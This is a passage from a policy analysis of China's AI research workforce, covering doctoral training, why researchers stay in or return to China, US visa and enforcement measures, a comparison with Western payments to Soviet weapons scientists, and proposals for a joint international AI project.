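China probably doesn't yet have enough home-trained professors at the top of the field to do without returnees. In the OpenReview data, fewer than a hundred people a year earned Chinese doctorates in the early classes, which produced most of today's senior professors. The sample's publication window excludes few professors who still supervise good students, because they usually co-author their students' papers. In the same data, many people from the older classes who had studied abroad returned to China, so returnees probably hold a large share of the senior posts.

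Official figures suggest more domestic training, though they cover all of science and engineering. China Daily's *More Chinese students seek domestic master's, PhD degrees* reports that almost 80 percent of the 139 new members elected to China's two national academies in 2019 had earned a master's or a doctorate in China. Someone with a master's from Nanjing and a doctorate from Stanford would count, so the share with Chinese doctorates must be lower. The share of university teachers with any postgraduate degree rose from less than one in five in 1990 to nearly two in three in 2019.

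Part of what returnees bring is the judgement that doctoral students pick up from a good supervisor. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Times Higher Education article *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, says that they bring tacit knowledge, such as how to identify the most useful research questions. Research on returnees in other sciences suggests that colleagues who have never left China can learn this from them.

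Many people in China already seem to have this judgement. According to the AI Index, China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. Most of the known advisers of DeepSeek's staff had trained in China too. A professor who returned to China at 35 can supervise students for another 25 or 30 years. If Chinese students lost all access to foreign universities, the returnees already teaching in China would continue until the large classes of the 2020s were old enough to replace them.

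On balance, China can already train enough people to replace its students and junior researchers. It still relies on foreign training for part of its senior staff, but this reliance should shrink during the 2030s as home-trained researchers move into senior positions.

### First jobs

Universities now rarely build frontier models. Of the 95 notable models that the AI Index lists for 2025, companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Chinese organisations contributed to 30 of the 95, and Alibaba accounts for 11. So only a few companies can give new graduates experience building frontier models, and some of their model teams have only a few hundred people.

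China therefore trains many more AI PhDs than its frontier companies could hire. The number of places on these companies' teams probably limits the supply of frontier expertise. If a foreign project hired away an experienced engineer, the company could fill the vacancy in weeks, but the replacement would need a year or two of work on large training runs to become as useful.

The job market is mixed for everyone else. McKinsey expects China to be short of up to four million AI professionals by 2030, according to Zou. But 济南大学高等教育研究院's *高教资讯* (2026) warns that universities have blindly expanded software engineering and statistics, creating a surplus of graduates. Both may be right, since employers can lack experienced specialists while turning away beginners.

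The evidence on doctorates is older. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2019 Peking University study, which found that roughly two-thirds of doctoral graduates in private companies did no research and development. They also cite a survey by the recruitment firm Zhaopin, in which 11 percent of 2020 doctoral graduates were still looking for work around graduation, compared with 28 percent of those with first degrees. The pandemic may have raised both figures. *Top schools report more grads than undergrads* (Zhao, 2024) describes worries about how so many postgraduates will fare in the job market.

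If jobs stay scarce, fewer good students may think a doctorate is worth the years it takes. Weak demand could also lead some of the 24,000 student researchers to leave the field after publishing a paper or two to get their degrees. China's research workforce would then be young partly because of high turnover.

### What could slow the supply

Rapid expansion usually puts quality at risk, but the evidence up to 2019 was fairly reassuring. About 43 percent of Chinese doctorates that year came from the country's most elite universities, and universities under central ministries accounted for roughly two-thirds of the growth in new doctoral students between 2015 and 2019. However, enrolment has nearly doubled since 2018, and the number of experienced supervisors is very unlikely to have doubled too. Students may now get less time with a professor, which matters most for the judgement they learn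 by working alongside one.

China also attracts few foreign students and researchers. In 2018 only about 7 percent of its doctoral students were foreign, whereas foreigners earned 42 percent of American STEM doctorates in the 2010s. Agarwal's *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing* gives a more recent American figure of 38 percent for science and engineering, and reports that about two-thirds of those graduates are still in the country ten years later. China's efforts to recruit established foreign AI researchers have also had little success, according to The Straits Times. China therefore misses out on most of the world's talent, but its supply of researchers depends very little on other governments' decisions, while America's depends heavily on visas.

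The fall in births will take longest to have an effect. In 2025, 14.6 million children started primary school, down from 16.2 million the year before, according to *2024 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2025), and kindergarten enrolment fell by a tenth. But a child who started school in 2025 will not finish a doctorate until about 2046. The age groups just ahead are still growing, with 18.6 million children leaving primary school in 2025 and 17.2 million leaving lower secondary school, so the number of people old enough to complete a doctorate should keep rising until about 2040. After that, the government could maintain the number of doctorates by admitting a larger share of each age group, since the 201,600 people who started one in 2025 equal only about 1 percent of the children who left primary school that year.

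## Why more researchers stay in China or go back: surveys, visa rules and pay

The share of top AI researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who work in China rose from 37 percent in 2019 to 69 percent in 2025. American policy drove some of them away through prosecutions, visa refusals and fees. Others stayed in China or returned because of jobs, family and recruitment schemes.

The reasons more researchers stay in China or return matter for a joint project abroad. If American restrictions account for most of the rise, a project that offered secure visas and fair treatment could draw researchers out of China again. It would have much less to offer someone who stayed in Beijing for a good supervisor and a good job.

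### American restrictions since 2018

The Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that it mostly targeted academics, typically for failing to disclose ties with Chinese institutions in federal grant applications. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, an MIT professor of mechanical engineering. After Chen's arrest in January 2021, the laboratory closed and the research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department formally ended the programme on February 23, 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Because so few scientists were prosecuted, any effect on the wider community must have come through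 fear.

A second measure, which President Trump issued in May 2020, keeps some people from entering at all. Proclamation 10043 denies student and exchange visas to certain Chinese citizens at graduate level and above. The White House said it was aimed at people associated with Chinese entities that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's website, reports that the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the order by autumn 2020 and refused another 1,964 in fiscal year 2021. The Biden administration kept the order in force.

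Those refusals equal about a third of the science and engineering doctorates that Chinese citizens earn in America each year, though the comparison is loose because the order also covers master's students and visiting researchers. The order may soon affect more people in AI. In June 2026 the Defense Department published a new list of "Chinese military companies" that includes Alibaba and Baidu, and Law and Border's *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that ties to a listed company may lead to a visa refusal. A student who had worked on Alibaba's Qwen models could have trouble starting a doctorate in California.

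The newest restrictions concern the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that an employer has to request. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. Students who switched to an H-1B while already in the United States were exempt (Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly*, 2026), so most Chinese graduates of American universities could avoid the fee.

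A federal court in Massachusetts struck the fee down on June 8, 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, the court reasoned that the payment was really a tax. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026) reports that on July 24 an appeals court refused to reinstate the fee while the government appeals. Trump extended the proclamation to September 2027 anyway, but at the end of September 2026 the government still could not collect the fee.

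A different fee would affect Chinese graduates more. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the yearly limit on H-1Bs, including those for people with advanced American degrees. Most petitions from universities don't count towards the limit, so companies would pay most of the fees. A large AI company could afford them more easily than a start-up. At the end of September this was still only a proposal.

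Neither fee can explain the rise in China's retention rate up to 2025, because researchers submitted their papers for that year's NeurIPS conference in the spring, before the first fee existed. The AAU, an association of American research universities, reports 17 percent fewer new international students in 2025–26, but that fall also came too late. If American policy contributed to the rise, it must have done so through the earlier measures.

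### Fear among scientists already in America

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 to study the effects of the China Initiative.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
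| Find it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Have had federal grants and now wish to avoid applying | 45% of grant recipients |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |

When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Of those who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to avoid grants, while junior academics and grant holders were the most likely to consider moving abroad. Yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

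These shares are probably too high. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which grew out of the Chen case, distributed the survey through Chinese-American professional associations and alumni groups. People who felt harmed by the China Initiative were more likely to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues point out both problems and say they exaggerate the harm. They add that two similar surveys gave consistent results, though surveys that recruit in similar ways could share the same bias. The survey also left out everyone working in industry, including at AI companies.

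The survey is good evidence that many scientists were afraid, but poor evidence of how many would leave. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a hundred Chinese-origin AI researchers from 2019, and 13 of them left American institutions within six years. If 61 of the hundred had considered leaving, and all 13 came from that group, only about one in five of those who considered it went. "Leaving" in the survey could also mean moving to Canada or Britain, not just to China.

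### What students plan and what graduates do

Students' plans are more specific, though still uncertain. *Study of Chinese Graduate Students in the United States* (Himelfarb, Esipova and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,252 people, mostly in science and engineering. The Open Society Foundations paid for it, and the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, advised on the questions. The Migration Policy Institute's *Amid Declining U.S. Enrollment, Many Chinese Students Cite Negative Experiences* reports that students were split fairly evenly between staying and returning. Among women, 48 percent wanted to stay in the United States and 33 percent planned to return to China. Among men, the figures were 40 percent and 43 percent.

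Those planning to return most often gave family as the main reason (41 percent), followed by economic prospects in China (23 percent) and discrimination in America (21 percent). About three times as many therefore cited family or China's economy as cited discrimination. Discrimination may still matter more than these answers suggest. At least 60 percent had experienced it, and those who experienced it on campus were 4.6 times as likely to plan to return. But planning to return could also partly shape students' experiences in America. Himelfarb and colleagues found that students planning to return mixed mostly with other Chinese students and relied more on Chinese media, and someone who already expects to leave has less reason to build a life in America.

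Many of the students who planned to return did not mean to do so soon. Two-thirds of them first wanted to use the scheme that lets foreign graduates work in America for one to three years, and 24 percent also hoped for an H-1B visa. Someone who plans at 25 to return eventually may have a green card and children in school by 35, and may no longer want to leave.

Plans stated at graduation are a much better guide to who stays than the student survey. CSET cites earlier research showing that doctoral graduates' plans correlate strongly with the share who stay. About 83 percent of the Chinese graduates of 2012–15 intended to stay, close to the official five-year stay rates of 83 to 88 percent for classes of that decade. Among the graduates of 2020–23, 79 percent intended to stay, which suggests a slightly lower stay rate later this decade, but still far from the even split in the student survey.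 That survey includes master's students and students years from finishing, many of whom will never join the group that the official figures follow.

Not all returnees choose to return. In a survey of former Chinese students, the China Data Lab at the University of California, San Diego found that more had tried and failed to find a job or another way to stay in America than before. The increase was large among undergraduates and slight among graduate students. Counts of returnees include both these people and those who turned down a job at a company like Google for a professorship at a university like Tsinghua.

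### Departures before and after 2018

If the China Initiative drove scientists out, departures should have accelerated after it began. To test this, Xie and colleagues searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a publication database, for authors with Chinese surnames who published first from an American address and later only from a Chinese one. The table gives their counts for engineering and computer science, the category that includes AI. The last two columns show the 2010–18 trend extended past 2018, one assuming the same percentage growth (about 12 percent a year) and the other the same number of extra moves each year (about 15).

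| Year | Moves from the US to China | Same percentage growth | Same yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77 | | |
| 2014 | 138 | | |
| 2018 | 196 | | |
| 2019 | 202 | 220 | 211 |
| 2020 | 244 | 248 | 226 |
| 2021 | 298 | 278 | 241 |
| **Total, 2019–21** | **744** | **746** | **677** |

There were no extra departures by the first measure and 67 (9 percent of the total) by the second. Xie and colleagues write that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018, which is true of the number of moves but hardly of the growth rate. The rise began long before 2018, since the database has only three such moves for 2000.

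The data end in December 2021, which causes two opposite errors. Papers appear months or years after a move, so the data will miss some people who left the United States because of the China Initiative. But someone who published from Shanghai in 2021 and from Boston again in 2022 counts as having left for good, which inflates the number of departures in the last years.

The later published version of the study reports a sharper change. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises it as a 75 percent increase in departures after 2018. The published study covers all fields and all destinations, and the number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The centre doesn't say which years it compared. If it compared the average for 2019–21 with the average for 2010–18, steady growth of 10 percent a year would by itself produce a 74 percent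 rise. Such growth would also give about 19,500 departures from 2010 to 2021, close to the 19,955 that Xie and colleagues counted. So the 75 percent increase can't be taken as the effect of the China Initiative.

The share of departing scientists who moved to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 percent. Moves there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760 a year, while moves to all other countries rose from about 470 to about 860. Better jobs in China would attract people only to China, whereas scientists leaving out of fear could also go to Toronto, London or Singapore. The pattern therefore fits a growing attraction to China better than a growing pressure to leave, although frightened people may also prefer to go home.

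*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) provides the best estimate of how US-China tensions affected students and researchers. Flynn and colleagues used career histories and publications to compare changes among ethnically Chinese students and scientists with changes in a comparison group over the same years. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Among ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States, productivity fell by 8 to 11 percent and the rate at which they left the country rose by 10 percent. Flynn and colleagues argue that formal policy changes don't fully explain these effects and that perceived hostility also deterred people.

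Their method removes causes that affect both groups equally, such as a general shortage of research money. It may not fully remove the growing attraction of jobs in China, which would affect ethnically Chinese scientists far more than others. If so, part of the effect they attribute to conditions in America is due to jobs in China. Even if their estimate is right, the effect on people already in America is small. A 10 percent rise in departures would account for about one of the 13 people who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's group. The effect on students deciding where to do a doctorate is larger, and it matters more because new students keep joining the pool of researchers.

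### Pay, frontier work and recruitment in China

Salary does little to explain why researchers return to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that Chinese technology companies are closing the pay gap, but that Silicon Valley packages are still often two or three times as large. A foreign project that relied on high pay, as the draft treaty on superintelligence suggests, would offer Chinese researchers something American companies already do.

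Salary comparisons leave out shares, which can be worth more than a researcher's salary if a young company's value rises quickly. According to 冯, few people have left DeepSeek since it raised outside money, as would be expected if staff now hold shares they don't want to give up. But no study has compared the equity that Chinese and American laboratories give their researchers, so the idea that shares keep researchers from leaving is plausible but rests on one example.

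Lee puts more weight on the cutting-edge work that researchers can now do in China. Lee also mentions the "bamboo ceiling", the barriers to promotion that many Asians face in American organisations. A researcher who expects to run a laboratory in Shenzhen but hold a subordinate position in California may accept half the pay to work in Shenzhen. But Lee also says that Chinese academics face bureaucratic and political constraints, and that some returnees lose their foreign collaborators.

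The Chinese government has also offered researchers money to return. The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered leading scientists large payments and grants. Reuters reported in 2023 that a quieter successor, the Qiming plan, was offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Such sums could sway someone who was undecided. Still, very few students in the 2024 survey said that any recruitment plan had influenced them. These plans are mostly for established scientists, so students may not be the right people to ask. But moves to China were rising before the Thousand Talents Plan began, which also counts against a large effect. In Xie and colleagues' data, moves by engineers and computer scientists rose from three in 2000 to 31 in 2007.

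In October 2025 China added the K visa, which lets foreign scientists and engineers work there without an employer's sponsorship, according to Kim's *Coming Home*. Chinese citizens don't need a visa to work in China, so the K visa could bring back only people who have taken another nationality. There may be many such people, since China doesn't allow dual nationality and more than half of Chinese immigrants in the United States have become American citizens. China introduced the visa after the 2025 conference papers were written.

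Kim emphasizes ageing parents more. The one-child policy, in force from 1980 to 2015, produced about 150 million only children, and the oldest are now in their forties. An engineer in Cupertino whose parents are in Wuhan may have no sibling to look after them. This is consistent with the 41 percent of students who gave family as their main reason for returning. The pressure will grow as more parents reach old age. It hasn't yet shown up in the ten-year stay rates, but those cover people who graduated in their late twenties or early thirties, whose parents were mostly still healthy.

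Most news reports on returnees are collections of cases. The Financial Times, relying on headhunters, described more than thirty returns in 2026. Headhunters know who moved and earn money when people do, but they seldom keep a public record of those who declined. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong of CNN counted at least 85 scientists in all fields who left the United States for Chinese institutions between the start of 2024 and late 2025, including over half a dozen AI experts. Neither tally divides the returns by the number of people who could have returned, so neither gives a rate. Thirty departures would not be unusual, since about 60 NeurIPS authors a year probably move from America to China.

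### How much a change of policy could reverse

Flynn and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation for AI. Of every 100 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees in 2025, about 40 had gone abroad for graduate study, and 11 of those had come back. If tensions cut the number going abroad by 15 percent, about 47 would have gone without them. If the extra seven had returned at the same rate, five of them would now be working abroad. The lower stay rate and the higher exit rate add perhaps two more people. By this estimate, American hostility accounts for about seven of the 32 percentage points by which China's retention rate rose between 2019 and 2025.

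That figure is too high in one respect, because some of the 40 went to countries other than the United States. But AI students likely met more suspicion than chemists did, because American officials worry more about AI than about most fields, and that would make the figure too low. Even doubling it to 14 points would leave more than half of the rise unexplained.

China's retention rate had already reached 57 percent in 2022, so 20 of the 32 percentage points of the rise came before the second Trump administration and its visa fees, and before DeepSeek and Moonshot existed. The chance to join a famous Chinese start-up may help to explain the last 12 points, but not the first 20.

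Two other changes came early enough that they could have raised the retention rate. Chinese universities were expanding graduate study, and the number of doctorates they awarded rose by almost a third between 2019 and 2022. A student with a good place at Tsinghua has less reason to leave. The pandemic also made it hard to travel to the United States in 2020 and 2021, and some students who would have gone abroad must have started a doctorate at home instead. Nobody has separated the two effects. But if the pandemic had been the main cause, the retention rate should have levelled off or fallen once travel resumed, and instead it rose another 12 points.

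If the United States removed every restriction and won back all the trust it had lost, China's retention rate would fall from 69 percent to about 62 percent, and its share of the world's top AI researchers would fall by about four points, to roughly 35 percent. With the doubled estimate, the share would be about 31 percent, still higher than in 2022. A full reversal is also unlikely, because some people who have built careers and families in China would stay even if the rules changed.

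Better terms would be most effective with people who already want to be abroad, such as students who hope to work in America for a few years before going home and graduates who looked for a job there but didn't find one. Offering a visa and a job at graduation could keep many of them. This would do less for people already working in China, and Beijing can also stop some of them from leaving. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

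The newest restrictions could push more researchers to stay in China or go back than these estimates suggest. If the 2025 and 2026 measures kept a student from starting a doctorate in the United States, that student would normally finish one elsewhere between 2029 and 2032, so most of the effect on where researchers work has yet to appear.

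## The Soviet weapons scientists as a comparison

After 1991, Western states paid about as many Soviet weapons scientists as China has AI researchers today. But the Soviet scientists were far poorer, and few young people were joining them.

### Numbers and money

Nobody had an exact count of Soviet weapons scientists. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists worked at institutes that developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles when the Soviet Union fell. The estimate came from officials at the two centres that paid these scientists, one in Moscow and a smaller one in Kiev, and it leaves out thousands of junior scientists and technicians.

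The Moscow centre, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), paid 75,180 people between 1994 and 2012, including 60,979 in Russia, according to its *Annual Report 2012*. Its projects cost $868 million, or about $48 million a year, and scientists received $541 million in direct payments. These payments averaged about $7,200 per person over the 18 years.

The 75,180 include technicians, junior staff and people who had never worked on weapons, so that figure can't be compared directly with the estimate of senior scientists. GAO reports that by the end of 2000 the two centres had employed about 21,000 senior weapons scientists, between 28 and 70 percent of the estimated total of senior scientists. The State Department guessed, based on anecdotes, that the share was about half.

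Most of them worked for the centres only part-time. In 2001, ISTC paid $29.9 million to 22,704 people for work that added up to 6,020 full-time years. On average, each person worked on its projects for about a quarter of the year and received roughly $1,300. On American-funded projects in 2000, only 3 percent of the senior scientists worked 200 days or more. The agreements allowed Russian scientists to spend the rest of their time on nuclear weapons research for their own institutes.

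Such small payments mattered because ordinary pay had collapsed. The centres paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian earned about $4. Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, surveyed employees in five nuclear cities and found that more than 62 percent earned less than $50 a month. An extra $1,300 would have more than tripled such an employee's yearly income. One signing bonus under China's Qiming recruitment plan is worth 60 to 100 times what ISTC paid the average scientist over 18 years, before adjusting for inflation.

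### Why the pool was closed

Weapons work was secret, so people could learn it only inside the institutes that did it. Ten closed cities formed the core of the nuclear complex, and many of them appeared on no public map until 1992. Once the Russian government agreed to cooperate, Western governments knew where to find most of the people they wanted to reach. In the closed city of Arzamas-16, about 50 projects supported some 1,200 scientists for half their time, according to the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996). But four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the State Department could not reach their scientists.

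Few people were entering the field. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and the National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996) reports that salaries often went unpaid for months. Some institute directors told GAO that about half their staff had left within two years of the collapse. Most who left were junior scientists, technicians and support staff, so the institutes lost many of the people who might have replaced the senior experts. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* also describes few new recruits to Russian science, though no source gives a yearly figure for weapons work.

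The shortage of recruits didn't last, and Western money helped end it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a similar US Department of Energy programme. Of the 6,453 people paid on 97 projects, 15 percent were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* traces this partly to how the programmes measured success. Counting scientists on research projects was easier than creating permanent civilian jobs, and younger experts were often keen to join a project for a while before going back to weapons work.

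Russia also stopped needing the money. It announced in August 2010 that it was leaving ISTC. By then it held almost $500 billion in currency reserves, and its ambassador in Washington called the programme "a little bit outdated", according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011). China's ability to pay its own experts today is much closer to Russia's in 2010 than in 1992.

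### What the payments changed

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) tested whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work for states that might want weapons of mass destruction. It surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied.

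The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 21 percent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. Among grant recipients the share was 12 percent, compared with 25 percent among the others. (Those two rates average 18.5 percent, so the overall figure presumably covers a slightly different group.)

The 13-point gap is too large to be chance, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists with strong reputations and foreign contacts were probably more likely to win grants and could also find work in Germany or the United States more easily. Unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison group, since they too had looked for Western money. But there were only about 70 of them, and Ball combined them with people who had never applied.

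If the grants did cause the whole gap, they were cheap, since changing one scientist's mind would have cost about $55,000 at ISTC's average of $7,200 per person. But about one in eight recipients would still have considered going, which is a high rate when a few experts could do serious damage, although considering a move is a much smaller step than making one.

The survey has two other weaknesses. ISTC's American programme paid for it to evaluate its own work, and the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, which employed the nuclear weapons designers. Ball and Gerber found that people with experience of weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go, so the designers may not have answered very differently. Tikhonov surveyed experts in the nuclear cities and found that 14 percent wanted to work outside Russia. At three missile enterprises, 21 percent said they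 would work in another country's military complex.

A study of emergency grants provides much stronger evidence of cause and effect, but about a different outcome. In 1993 a foundation created by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 28,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) compared scientists who just qualified with others who just missed. For example, two physicists with nearly identical records might each have published three such papers, one starting in 1988 and the other in 1987. Only the first could get the money, and the difference between them was largely luck.

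The grants more than doubled the number of papers by scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science, and these effects lasted. An earlier version, Ganguli (2011), found that the effect on staying in science was strongest outside Moscow, where wages were lower and there were fewer other jobs. The grants seem to have reduced emigration only among scientists in Moscow. A further $1,000 for the research teams of the top applicants seems to have helped team leaders emigrate, probably because they kept publishing and so remained attractive to foreign employers.

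Ganguli's results provide little evidence about whether paying scientists can persuade them to refrain from certain work. The recipients did basic research, and the foundation asked them only to continue it. Ganguli also used publications to measure who had stayed in science, so a physicist who moved into secret weapons work would be counted the same way as one who opened a shop. The results show that a small payment can preserve expertise when almost no other money is available. Applicants had to have earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and there is no reason to expect a year's salary to have the same effect on someone with several good job offers.

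### The two groups side by side

| | Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s | China's AI researchers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists | 10,400 authors at one conference; 51,000 on a broader count that includes students |
| Yearly inflow | Very low, though no figure exists | Between 600 and 6,000 new AI doctorates |
| Pay compared with alternatives | Often under $50 a month; Western grants paid about five times the average Russian wage | Good pay at home; American packages often two or three times larger |
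| Secrecy of the knowledge | State secrets, kept inside known institutes | Most papers and much code are public; companies keep training methods secret |
| Does the home state want the work done? | Only in part: Russia kept its weapons programmes but could not pay all the scientists | Yes, and it is expanding the universities that train them |

The two groups are of similar size, even allowing for the different definitions, but China's researchers are harder to reach because new people keep joining the field. The two centres took about seven years to reach 21,000 senior scientists, and hardly anyone was joining their field at the start of that period. If China awards 3,000 AI doctorates a year, it will add another 21,000 people in seven years.

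Pay is another important difference. The Moscow centre had few competitors for a physicist in Arzamas-16 whose salary was three months late, but a project today would be bidding against Chinese and American companies for AI researchers.

China's AI researchers most resemble the Soviet weapons scientists in the secrecy of their work, at least those on companies' model teams. Their experience with large training runs is about as hard for outsiders to get as weapons design experience was. But a new weapons designer needed years of secret training, while thousands of people outside the model teams already know the public part of the AI work.

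### Keeping experts at home

The main objection to the comparison is that the Soviet programmes aimed to keep knowledge from third states such as Iran and North Korea, not from Russia itself. Alessi and Lehman judge ISTC's success by whether scientists stayed at home and did peaceful research. ISTC officials told the National Research Council that they had never aimed to end all weapons research in the former Soviet Union, so a designer who spent half the year on reactor safety and half on Russian warheads did not count as a failure. In AI, the home state is the rival, and a foreign project would most want to attract the researcher who stays in Beijing to build better models.

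Russia's consent is a poor guide to what China might accept. The Russian government had to approve every project before ISTC could fund it. It had more weapons scientists than it could pay, so it lost little by letting them do civilian work for part of the year, whereas Beijing would be giving up work that it wants done.

Harmless work would also be harder to find for AI researchers. ISTC could pay an aircraft engineer to study noise or a biologist to look for vaccines. Reviewers could separate civilian work from weapons work for most projects, though they sometimes had trouble. They rejected a rocket for launching several satellites at once because it could also have carried several warheads. An AI researcher's civilian work, however, may consist of making a general-purpose model more capable, which is the skill that a joint project would want to contain.

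Even the programmes for Soviet weapons scientists drew criticism for strengthening the home state. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told The Moscow Times that the money had probably done as much harm as good by supporting weapons institutes. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, replied that those institutes were little threat compared with the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea. Ryan's defence wouldn't work for a project meant to limit China's own AI.

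Defenders of the comparison can reply that spread to third states is a worry with AI too. A government that can't yet train a frontier model could hire people who have done it elsewhere. China might well help to prevent this, since such hiring would erode its own lead, and it has already told some leading researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. China and the United States could agree to keep certain know-how from other countries while competing with each other, much as Russia and the United States did with nuclear weapons.

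This reply is persuasive for that narrower aim, but an agreement would have to cover more than emigration. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that know-how was increasingly leaving the former Soviet states through courses for foreign specialists. In July 1998, for example, Russia closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg. China's universities also teach foreign doctoral students, and Chinese companies that release their models openly give other countries many of the benefits without any researcher moving.

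Payments would probably also achieve less than they did in Russia, where Ball and Gerber's respondents had seen their salaries collapse. A foreign government would have to outbid a good salary to hire a Chinese engineer, so few engineers would accept out of poverty, and a programme to keep them at home would have little hardship to relieve. There seems to be no comparable survey of engineers at companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

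## Whether a joint project could hold a pool that keeps growing

A joint project could include China's AI researchers by hiring them one at a time, paying their institutes for agreed work in China, or admitting the Chinese state as a member. China trains so many new researchers each year that hiring would do little to contain their know-how, and paying institutes could even enlarge the pool. Admitting the state would avoid the problem of numbers, but the terms proposed so far give Beijing little reason to join.

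### How the proposals treat rivals

Many proposals for a joint AI project borrow the name of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A comment on *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. They have little else in common. Some would build a public alternative to commercial laboratories or improve Europe's supply of computing power, others would test models, and a few would build frontier models jointly.

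The European versions leave China out. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, would start with the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at lower tiers, without access to sensitive technology. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that don't want to depend on either the United States or China. Both plans aim to give their members advanced AI of their own. If they worked, they would spread expertise in training frontier models to more countries instead of containing it.

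Other proposals would reduce the number of places where people can learn this. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* suggests merging frontier efforts into one highly secure project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and would make its consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium would attract leading researchers with money, prestige and computing resources that nobody else had. *Taking control* (2023) adopts the same plan and would recruit "from around the world".

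Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may conflict with security. They propose that many countries observe the ban on outside development while only a few people do the most advanced research. The consortium would select those people for their expertise and country of origin, and check them for conflicts of interest and security risks. An engineer who had run large training jobs at Alibaba would easily meet the standard for expertise but might well fail the security check. If such engineers failed, the consortium would turn away some of the people whose skills it most needed to contain.

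### Hiring researchers one at a time

The consortium's staff would work in separate compartments under "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign non-disclosure agreements that carried a possible prison sentence, and non-compete clauses that barred them from similar AI work after they left. These rules would bind only the people who joined. If one of them went home to Shanghai, the consortium would need a Chinese court to enforce the non-compete clause. The rules would also deter some recruits. Forethought expects that even American researchers would need persuading to accept "arduous" security measures.

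If the rules failed, hiring could spread know-how to China. If 2,000 researchers joined a project and then moved to China at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 200 would go within six years. That is more than the 177 contributors to Alibaba's Qwen3, and all 200 would have worked at the frontier. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from 1942 to 1946 with 130,000 people working on it at its peak, but Soviet spies got the bomb's design out of Los Alamos.

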